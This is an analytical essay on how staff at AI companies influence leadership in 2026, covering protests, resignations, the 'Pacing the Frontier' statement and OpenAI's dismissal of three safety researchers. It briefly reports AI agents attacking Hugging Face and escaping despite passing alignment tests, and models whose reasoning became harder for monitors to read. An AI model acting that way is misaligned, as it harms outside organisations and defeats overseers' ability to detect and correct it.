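The protest at Google failed. Close to 600 employees signed a letter against a classified deal when news of it leaked, and a researcher at Google DeepMind put the number of signatories at around 1,000 by early May. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, wrote on X, "I spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this." Turner said Google had no veto over how the government used its models and had agreed to modify the models' safety filters on request. The contract says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this does not bind the Pentagon.

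Staff protest worked at Google in 2018 but failed in 2026, probably mainly because refusing the Pentagon had become riskier. In 2018 Google could give up Maven and lose only one customer's business. By 2026 several rivals had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products after Anthropic refused. Google's executives could reasonably fear the same punishment, and a thousand employees' signatures did not outweigh that risk. Layoffs had also weakened the staff's position, and many employees did not know about the contract because Google never clearly told them it was negotiating one.

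Staff also took the argument to court. Hours after Anthropic sued over its designation as a "supply chain risk", more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting their competitor. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing Anthropic would harm American competitiveness in AI. The signatories ranged from junior staff to Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists. But they were asking a judge to restrain the government, so even a victory would not mean that staff had changed their own company's decision.

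### A donation and several state laws

OpenAI's staff had more success opposing a political donation. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). The group campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). Some OpenAI researchers openly criticised it.

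On 1 June 2026 OpenAI tried to distance itself from the group without asking Brockman to stop giving to it. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026) stated that no outside political group spoke for the company and that Brockman was giving in a personal capacity. The chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed the statement for employees that day, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). By the end of September Brockman had told staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

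This is good evidence that staff influenced the decision. Brockman announced it to the staff, some of whom had demanded it, and the reason he gave fits an internal quarrel better than a change of political opinion. Lovely's account also draws on internal Slack messages. But there was also a public backlash, which may have made the donation just as distracting outside the company. The concession was also an easy one, since $25 million is less than a thousandth of Brockman's stake in OpenAI and the group had other wealthy backers.

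Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. In Illinois, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed an AI safety bill before the legislature passed it in May, and the governor signed it on 6 July (Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). The new law requires annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices (Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*).

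OpenAI announced its support for four more California bills on 9 September. One would create a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and another would set standards for AI auditors. The other two cover children's use of companion chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic genes. The legislature had already passed all four, so OpenAI's support could only help persuade the governor to sign.

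OpenAI explains its change of mind differently. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company had reconsidered some of the bills because of a "recent jump in capabilities" (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). A spokesperson told Curi that technological progress "ultimately drives our policy positions".

That explanation is plausible, because an executive who opposed audits a year earlier has good reason to reconsider if a new model can do several days of a skilled researcher's work. But OpenAI supported the Illinois bill by May, so a jump in capability shortly before September cannot explain that support, although earlier progress might.

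OpenAI's explanation is also compatible with staff influence, because executives learn much of what they know about a model from the researchers who test it. Lehane cited an essay in which the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". If researchers persuaded the leadership by showing what the models could do, both the staff and the spokesperson are right.

Self-interest may also explain OpenAI's change of position on these bills. People close to the companies told Curi that executives now see some regulation as inevitable and want to shape it in their favour. The evidence that staff caused the change is therefore weaker than the evidence about Brockman's donation.

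### Pacing the Frontier

Many executives supported one staff campaign in 2026. In July, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the automation of AI research. They wrote that leading companies think they could be close to automating it, and that capabilities might then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that society might need more time, but that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

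The staff wanted the option to slow down or pause later. As Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they did not ask anyone to do so immediately.

*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signers on the day it was published, 1,171 soon after, and 1,386 by September. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October counted 394 signers from the company (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). That would be 34% of the July total of 1,171, or 28% of the September total.

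The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. OpenAI's signers included Pachocki and the chief research officer, Mark Chen. Other signers included Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, Google's head of AI safety; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement.

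An Anthropic engineer who signed alongside Amodei was lobbying a government on a point where the company agreed, so signing was not dissent. Some signers may have wanted their own company to slow down at once, but this was not in the statement, which leaders could support without changing any release dates.

The statement could be seen as a way for executives to take over a protest, since it let them express concern while leaving the next step to Washington. It also gave them an excuse, because it says competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. But if that is true, a letter demanding that one company stop would not have addressed the main problem. An executive who wants to slow down but fears losing to a rival would sensibly ask for what the signers requested.

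The statement also helped staff by making agreement public. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helped establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else knows it. An OpenAI researcher who worries about automated research no longer has to guess whether Pachocki is worried too, and can raise the concern in a meeting without seeming odd. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

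Later decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic were consistent with the statement. In September Lehane called for international standards on "when and how development should slow or stop", and in late November Amodei paused Anthropic's releases. But Pachocki and Amodei had both signed the statement, so these decisions may simply reflect what they already believed. Amodei's pause applied to releases, while the statement was about the pace of development.

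Meta's leaders disagreed. When Zhao signed, he warned that AI was progressing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for". On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that competition and legal liability already give companies enough reason to act individually on safety (CNA, *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*, 2026). ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) also reports that he left safety to each company.

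Zuckerberg has a point about liability, since a company that expects to pay for the damage its models cause has a reason to prevent it. But that reason is weaker for a disaster whose damages would far exceed what the company could pay. Competition can also reward whichever company releases first. Zhao's and Zuckerberg's positions are partly compatible, because someone could want the option to slow down and hope never to use it. Still, the signers said that companies struggle to slow down alone, and Zuckerberg thinks they have enough reason to act alone. The statement itself hadn't changed, but Zhao's signature looked much more like dissent after Zuckerberg said this publicly.

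There is no sign that Zhao and the other signers at Meta changed Zuckerberg's mind. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argues that Meta's new models and Zuckerberg's refusal together end any hope of pacing, because coordination fails if one party won't comply. This is a strong argument against a voluntary agreement but a weaker one against what the signers requested, since governments can impose rules on a company that doesn't volunteer.

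### When staff make a company harder to deal with

When staff can overturn executives' decisions, the company can lose standing with policymakers. Sources told Curi that policymakers in Washington are frustrated with AI companies that switch between opposing and supporting a proposal. One person close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and citing an accord it had recently signed with the president.

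The complaint raises a real problem, even though the critic is anonymous and may simply dislike the policies that the researchers favour. Suppose Altman promises a senator that OpenAI will support a bill if it includes a particular compromise. If his researchers can make him withdraw that support a month later, the senator has less reason to offer the compromise. Researchers who want companies to slow down together should worry about this too, because an agreement to do so depends on leaders who can keep their promises.

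Staff pressure can strengthen a negotiator. If Altman can truthfully tell officials that accepting a certain clause would make his best researchers leave, the officials may drop it. This works best when the staff's limits are clear before the talks begin. A protest after the contract is signed, like the one at OpenAI in early 2026, leaves the chief executive to apologise and reopen the deal. Leaders can avoid some of this by consulting staff earlier, though they may be unable to share the details of a classified contract.

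### Will automation weaken the staff?

Researchers have power because AI companies need them, but the companies are trying to depend on them less. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* in September 2026 that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Lehane wrote that such systems would work "under human supervision" on both deep learning and alignment.

Suppose a company has 2,000 researchers who all contribute equally. If 500 of them leave, it loses a quarter of its research. If AI agents do 80% of the work and the 2,000 people share the rest equally, it loses only 5% when the same 500 leave. The company could then probably wait for the protesters to come back, or manage without them.

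This simple calculation may exaggerate the decline. As long as agents still need direction, a researcher who manages fifty of them may be worth more to the company, so staff power could rise before it falls. Even when agents do 80% of the work, the rest may include jobs that all the other work depends on, such as checking whether an agent's results are correct. The few people who do those jobs would have great power, and such a small group could easily agree on a demand. But the company could also choose them for their loyalty to the leadership and pay them enough to keep them happy.

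The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan already sees some of this happening at Google, and said that shrinking headcounts had made it harder to mount the kind of resistance that ended the company's work on Maven. That is one person's impression, and technology companies also lay people off for reasons other than automation.

Automation would leave staff with some influence. A researcher who has seen a dangerous test result can still describe it to the board or a regulator, even if the company no longer needs her to write code. But a smaller staff means fewer people who might see such a result and speak up. If OpenAI meets its target, employees have little more than a year to use their present influence to secure rules that would still hold once they are easier to replace.

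Executives could fairly point out that researchers who ask governments for the means to slow automated AI research have a personal interest in slowing the automation of their own jobs. But many of these researchers also own shares that would probably rise in value if the automation succeeded, so it is far from obvious that self-interest explains their signatures.

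## Is it better to stay and argue or to resign?

Ruth can sign a letter with her colleagues, but if it fails she has to decide whether to keep working for the company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and attacked both Anthropic and OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right about the danger of AI, but he stayed at the company.

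### What Coxon claimed and Hubinger confirmed

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model gains most of its general abilities. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon said OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake for civilisation. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to get there first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

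Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its own rules. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it might later, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners" or skip steps in oversight. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the safety work was inadequate to the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone to build such systems.

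Most of what Coxon said was dissent, although Axios called him a whistleblower in its headline. He came closest to a disclosure when he said that executives privately express fears that they tone down for the press. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the resignation, quotes this claim.

He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave them all up. He kept his OpenAI shares, but he attacked both companies, so it is hard to see the resignation as a way to make money. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but it does not make his prediction more accurate. Four months is also a short time to learn whether anyone can change the minds of Anthropic's leaders.

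Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, added in a personal capacity that employees worry more the more senior they are.

The two men's jobs may help explain why only one of them resigned. Their estimates of the risk can't explain it, because a 10% chance of extinction would justify almost any precaution. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so by leaving the industry altogether he stopped contributing to what he feared. If Hubinger left, he would stop working on the problem that worries him most.

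### How Amodei and the politicians responded

Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a plan to slow the industry down. In it, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and those countries' governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

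The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him as saying the industry had lied about the risks "for too long", which is close to what Coxon had said about executives and the press.

They still disagreed about the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Paddo concludes, too harshly, that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". Evaluators with real access could embarrass Anthropic, and in ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), Coxon himself welcomed the essay as "a substantial step". Karpf (2026) makes a better objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He grants that Amodei may be sincere but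 points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

Coxon's resignation probably did not cause the essay. Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, both of which happened before the resignation. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) notes that Anthropic had also recently promised to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. A three-step plan probably takes more than four days to prepare, though the resignation may have sped it up and certainly brought it more readers.

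Politicians reacted quickly too. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency". Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). But according to paddo, he was already drafting one.

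On 5 October Coxon testified voluntarily to the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills. He said that on the current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. He also said that AI now wrote most of the companies' code and that people "do not check it that carefully anymore", as Gioino (2026) reported in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*. The remark about code is more useful to a legislator than the forecast, because an auditor could check it. It also seems hard to reconcile with what he had told Mills, unless he thought that careless checking was not yet compromising safety.

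Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, testified under subpoena at the same hearing. He said the agents in the Hugging Face attack had received reasonable scores on their alignment tests, and that OpenAI took days to discover what they had done.

### Earlier resignations

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, writing in a post that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The post reached about 6 million people. OpenAI dissolved his team, and Leike went to work at Anthropic.

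In February 2026 several safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*. One of them, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, reached about a million people. Eight days after Barrett's report, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause. The departures did not stop that change, though the company had presumably been preparing it for some time.

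Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 over its contract with the Pentagon. She objected to domestic surveillance without judicial oversight and to lethal weapons that act without human authorisation. In a statement quoted by Nolan, she said these were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI did renegotiate parts of the contract, but Altman had announced the changes several days before she resigned, so her resignation did not cause them. Her complaint at least concerned a document that OpenAI could amend, whereas leaders can respond to a general warning about the industry simply by agreeing with it.

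Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Leike's. Paddo attributes the difference to Hubinger, Marks and others who confirmed the warning while still working at the companies. That probably helped, but MPR News reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, before most of the replies could have mattered much. The public was also alarmed because AI agents had escaped that summer. Coxon told ABC News that he had not hoped for a big response and that the moment was "ripe". He had hoped for some response, though, since *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before he posted, as paddo notes.

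### How easy exit weakens voice

Albert Hirschman argued that people are less likely to speak up when they can easily leave. Those who care most about quality often leave first, and they would also have complained most effectively. He had seen this happen to the Nigerian railways, which kept providing poor service despite competition from trucks. The customers who might have forced the railways to improve sent their goods by road instead.

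AI researchers can find new jobs easily, so the same thing could happen at their companies. Suppose 100 people work in a research division and 30 of them object strongly to how the leaders run it. Each year a third of the objectors leave, along with a tenth of everyone else, and the company hires nobody. After one year 20 objectors and 63 others remain, so objectors make up 24% of the staff. After two years about 13 objectors and 57 others remain, which makes the share 19%. An executive who surveyed the staff would find that the share with strong objections had fallen from 30% to 19%, although nobody had changed their mind.

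Hiring only slows the decline in the share of strong objectors. If the company replaces everyone who leaves, and 30% of the recruits are strong objectors, the share still falls to about 21% after two years and eventually settles near 11%. The real figure could be lower, because people who are worried about a company are less likely to apply to it.

Resignations can also persuade people who stay. In the example without hiring, objectors would again make up 30% of the staff if the departures convinced about eight of the 57 others. A resignation that everyone discusses for weeks might persuade that many, but a quiet one probably would not.

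Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI over safety, and Leike later followed them to Anthropic. Coxon, who worked at both companies, found that people at Anthropic understood the danger much better than people at OpenAI. We would expect this if worried people had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, although Coxon is only one observer and the two companies may also recruit differently. The departures did not slow the AI race, and Anthropic is now one of the leading competitors in it.

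Exit and voice can also reinforce each other. A manager has more reason to listen to someone who might leave. Hirschman argued in a 1993 essay on East Germany that the mass departures of 1989 encouraged those who remained to protest. Similarly, on a small scale, Coxon's resignation from Anthropic gave Hubinger and Marks an occasion to say what they believed, and their replies made it hard to dismiss Coxon as having misunderstood the company.

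### Reasons to stay

Staff who stay can sometimes change a decision, as they probably did with Project Maven and Brockman's donation. They also see new test results. Coxon's knowledge of Anthropic's models will be out of date within months, whereas Hubinger can say what the newest model does, at least to colleagues.

The argument about replacements is harder to assess. Suppose Ruth's objections would delay one risky release in ten, and her replacement's would delay one in twenty. By staying, she delays an additional one in twenty, which matters a great deal if any of them could cause a disaster. But if her replacement would be just as careful, her staying makes no difference to the releases.

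Almost anyone can use this argument to justify almost any job. Marks applied it to whole companies when he wrote that they keep building AI partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Amodei uses a version of it when he writes that so many people could build AI that how they build it matters enormously. He may be right, but people tend to think well of their own judgement, so Ruth should ask a colleague with no stake in her decision who would replace her.

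Hirschman also thought people stay too long because leaving doesn't protect them from some harms. Parents can escape a school's bad teaching by moving their child, but nobody can escape the effects of a dangerous AI model by resigning from the company that built it. The worse the company becomes, the more a worried employee may feel needed there. Hirschman noted that officials who doubted the Vietnam War stayed in the US government for similar reasons. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections everyone could predict and therefore discount. A safety researcher whose advice executives always ask for and never follow may be in the same position.

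### Reasons to leave

People who give up money are more credible, and Coxon gave up all his Anthropic shares. Hubinger was credible for a different reason: he admitted that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence while he still worked there and had an incentive to make it look good. On what happens inside a company, a current employee who makes that kind of admission may be more credible than someone who gave up money.

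Complicity is a stronger reason to resign. On Michael Davis's theory, the test is whether a person's own work contributes to a serious wrong. Coxon told the New York council that he had spent the end of his time at Anthropic trying to "automate" himself, which was work on the process he thought most dangerous. It is less clear whether Hubinger's work meets the test. Alignment research may prevent a catastrophe, but it also makes models easier to sell and can reassure people that the company has the problem under control. Anyone who believes, as Hubinger does, that nobody has solved the problem can reduce the risk of false reassurance by saying so publicly.

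Resigning gives people less freedom to speak than one might expect. Hubinger and Marks were about as blunt as Coxon and kept their jobs, although staff at a company with less tolerant leaders might lose theirs. Former employees still have duties of confidentiality, and those who are free to speak don't always do so. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI without considering the company's interests, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). In 2025 he criticised Google's change of policy on military AI. But when the Pentagon pressured AI companies in 2026, Hinton said nothing publicly, according to Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

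Coxon's advice to other researchers is compatible with either staying or resigning. He asked them whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Hubinger could make that call without resigning. Researchers who share Coxon's fears but keep working on capabilities and say nothing have the least excuse.

### How to tell that staying has stopped working

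Alex Turner, the Google DeepMind scientist who opposed the company's classified contract with the Pentagon, tried hard to change it before he resigned on 9 June 2026. He posted objections in an internal channel and privately contacted the colleagues who reacted with a heart, telling them about a petition. About 250 people signed it within a day or two. Turner addressed it to Jeff Dean because he thought that Google would barely notice if 100 ordinary engineers quit but would be badly hurt if a few stars did.

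Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee military use. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, passed it to two senior policy executives. Turner told the New York council that they "never finished evaluating it" before Google signed.

Turner wanted Dean to threaten to leave, and guesses that he never did. Dean left Google later in the summer, after its chief executive tried to keep him, but nothing public connects his departure with the contract. If he left in protest, he did so too late to affect the terms, since a threat to resign can change a decision only if the leaders hear it before they decide.

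Turner treats the contract as a test of whether staff who cared about ethics had any influence. It may have been the clearest red line Google's AI project will ever face, and they did not get a single binding provision. If they had no influence then, he asks, when would they have any? He accepts that Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse, but says Google's terms were close to the worst he had imagined.

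The test works well for military contracts but may be too pessimistic about everything else. Refusing the Pentagon carried a risk of punishment that Google would not face over a safety test or a release date, so staff who failed to change the contract might still influence those decisions.

Ruth can better judge whether her leaders listen by looking at several decisions. Suppose each well-founded objection has a 30% chance of changing something important if they listen and a 2% chance if they don't, and she starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely. After one refusal, she should still put the chance that they listen at about 42%. After five refusals in a row it falls to 16%, and after ten to about 3%. One defeat is therefore a poor reason to resign, unless it concerns something she could not take part in. The calculation assumes that her objections are good and concern separate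 decisions. If most of them are wrong, the leaders may have refused ten times simply because they have good judgement.

How the leaders refuse also matters to her decision. If the chief executive explains which of her figures he disputes and what result would change his mind, she has lost this argument, but he may listen next time. It is a much worse sign if he promises to consider her evidence and then releases the model without answering her, just as Google signed while Turner's proposal was still waiting. It is worse still if he stops showing her the test results, because seeing them was one of her main reasons to stay.

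Before the release, she should choose a modest request that the company could grant, such as another month of tests by people who did not train the model, and write it down with a deadline. Otherwise it will be too easy to decide afterwards that some small concession was enough. Small concessions can matter, but one that requires no time or money from the company is weak evidence of influence.

People at Anthropic already have a promise they can use to help decide whether to stay. Amodei said in September that the company was committing to embedded evaluators "now". If the evaluators get the access he described and a serious warning from them delays a model, Hubinger has a good reason to stay. If they are still waiting for access when Anthropic finishes its next major model, or if the company overrides their warning without explaining why, Hubinger would have strong evidence that arguing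 from inside no longer works on the question he cares about most.

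## When does raising a concern become a breach of trust?

Outside evaluators can learn what happens inside a company only if its employees talk to them. On 12 September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to OpenAI. On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said they had broken its trust, but Korbak said talking to the organisation was his job.

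An employee can raise concerns in good faith and still break a confidentiality rule. A company can also punish a real breach more harshly because it dislikes the person's views. A genuine breach can therefore still be a pretext, meaning a stated reason that hides the real one. Proof that the three broke a rule would not settle whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who did the same things but had never criticised the company.

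### The two accounts

OpenAI has made only general allegations against the three employees it fired. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes the company's first statement, that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and adds that the alleged violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates models. On 9 October the company wrote that "a thorough investigation" had found breaches of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It also told NPR for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an evaluator. When TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken, OpenAI did not answer directly,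 according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

The company has been firmer about what did not cause the dismissals. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), it said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo on 7 October, an unnamed research leader had praised the three for their contributions to AI safety and told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

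The three published a letter on 8 October to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, and each gave a separate account on X. OpenAI has not published its reasons for each dismissal, so the second column of this table is based on what the employees say they heard.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the employee's account | The employee's answer | What neither side has publicly disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
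| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood | He was METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak of intellectual property | He never shared intellectual property, removed sensitive details from what he sent and checked in with his managers | He shared material with outsiders while working on commitments between companies |
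| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake | She could read the inbox and opened a sensitive message |

Wang's case didn't involve evaluators, so it may be part of what OpenAI meant by mishandling that went beyond evaluators. It's unclear from the company's wording whether each of the three broke several rules or they broke several between them. Korbak says that if he did something else wrong, nobody told him what it was. He may have left something out of his account, or OpenAI may have had reasons it chose not to give him.

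Reports also differ on how far OpenAI blames the dismissals on the contact with METR. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack when it spoke to *Fortune*. That is hard to reconcile with what Korbak and Balesni say they heard as they were leaving, although a spokesperson might have avoided the subject.

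Where details are missing, rumours have spread. On 1 September The Information published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model, which supposedly made the model harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues deny being the source and say the article damaged their efforts to limit such techniques across the industry. They also mention a rumour about a memo to the board, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. In its public statements, the company accuses them of neither, so neither should count against them.

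### Why the boundary was unclear

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records. Outside investigators need someone inside the company to tell them which records matter and what the records leave out. Korbak had this job, and he had also investigated why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. These models write out a chain of thought before they act, and researchers read it for signs of bad intentions. If METR had asked why OpenAI's monitors missed something, a full answer might have included details of how the company trains its models, which it has strong reasons to keep secret.

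Balesni had a similar difficulty with other companies. He was working on commitments not to build models whose reasoning nobody can monitor, and negotiating a limit on a technique is hard without discussing who uses it. Korbak and colleagues write that he did this work in discussion with board members and senior executives, and understood that they supported it. If so, it would be unfair to dismiss him merely for talking to outsiders a lot. But a director who supports an agreement between companies has not necessarily approved every document an employee sends to reach it.

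In their letter, the three call the investigation "without precedent" and say that OpenAI was still developing its policies for it during the work. OpenAI calls its policies "clear". Both can be true, because a company may have a clear rule against giving confidential information to anyone without approval and still not have decided whether approving METR to read a set of logs also lets an employee explain the unreleased model that produced them.

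Suppose Ruth is her company's contact for an outside evaluator, who asks why the retrained model so often wrote that it was probably being tested. Ruth describes part of the training method in her answer. The company has approved the evaluator to receive information but hasn't specified which subjects Ruth may discuss. Her manager could cite the same policy to praise her for a helpful answer or to report her for revealing a trade secret.

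Ruth can protect herself by writing to her manager before each call to say what she expects to discuss, and asking for a written reply. That may be too slow in an investigation that changes by the hour. The company can solve the problem much more easily by writing one list, so that every employee who deals with an outsider doesn't have to guess.

### The company's case for secrecy

Executives have good reasons to be strict about disclosure. A rival or hostile government that learns how a frontier model works can copy it without the safeguards, and a leaked training method is just as useful to a thief if the researcher who leaked it meant well. An honest recipient may have poor computer security. In the Hugging Face investigation, the records could also have shown how the agents broke into other organisations' systems, so a careless disclosure might have helped someone do it again.

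Insiders can also be a threat, so a frontier company's worry about its own staff isn't always just an excuse. On 9 October 2026, the day OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals, authorities arrested one of its engineers, who was accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Nothing public connects this case with the three researchers, and it would be unfair to treat it as evidence against them.

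A strict company may even be a better partner for evaluators. If employees pass on whatever they think is safe, executives will share less with outsiders. OpenAI has said more broadly that its work requires "a high degree of trust". An executive cannot check every message a researcher sends to METR, so must rely on the researcher's judgement about what to leave out. An executive who loses confidence in that judgement might reasonably move the researcher to other work or, in a serious case, dismiss them, even without proof of harm.

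OpenAI may also have good reasons not to publish its evidence. Describing the information would spread it further, and a detailed public accusation could expose the company to a defamation claim. But these reasons don't explain why the company would withhold the details from Korbak, who already knows what he told METR.

Secrecy can also protect leaders from embarrassment. A policy that covers all "sensitive" information may treat an unflattering test result like model weights, although a stranger could do enormous damage with the weights and could do little with the result except criticise the company. When a company accuses someone of mishandling information, the kind of information matters a great deal. OpenAI hasn't said which kind its accusation involved.

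### Gebru and Aschenbrenner

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company in a dispute over a research paper about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru asked for a fuller account of who had reviewed it and how, and said she would agree a date to leave if Google refused. She also sent an email to an internal mailing list, criticising the company's record on diversity and telling colleagues that their diversity work made no difference. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and that parts of her email fell short of what it expected from a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

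Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research and that Gebru had given reviewers a day's notice instead of the required two weeks. Members of her team answered that reviewers often approved papers on equally short notice. If so, Google enforced a real rule selectively, against a paper it disliked. Gebru had set conditions for staying, and Google could fairly reply that anyone who does so risks a refusal. But she had also offered to discuss a leaving date, and the company ended her employment before she could.

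Leopold Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI is closer to the events of 2026. He belonged to the superalignment team, and in April 2024 the company dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to a report that The Decoder summarised. Some people suspected a political motive because Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman five months earlier.

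In June 2024 Aschenbrenner gave his own account, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* discusses at length. He said the supposed leak was a document of ideas about safety and security, which he had checked for sensitive material and sent to three outside researchers for comments six months before. He had also written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and shared it with some directors. By his account, OpenAI told him the memo was the reason it was dismissing him rather than giving him a warning. The company later told *The New York Times* that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

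If Aschenbrenner is right, the company fired him for complaining to the board and used the document he sent as a pretext, though sending it may well have broken a rule. He wasn't opposed to secrecy, since he had asked the company in his memo to guard its secrets better.

### How to tell enforcement from pretext

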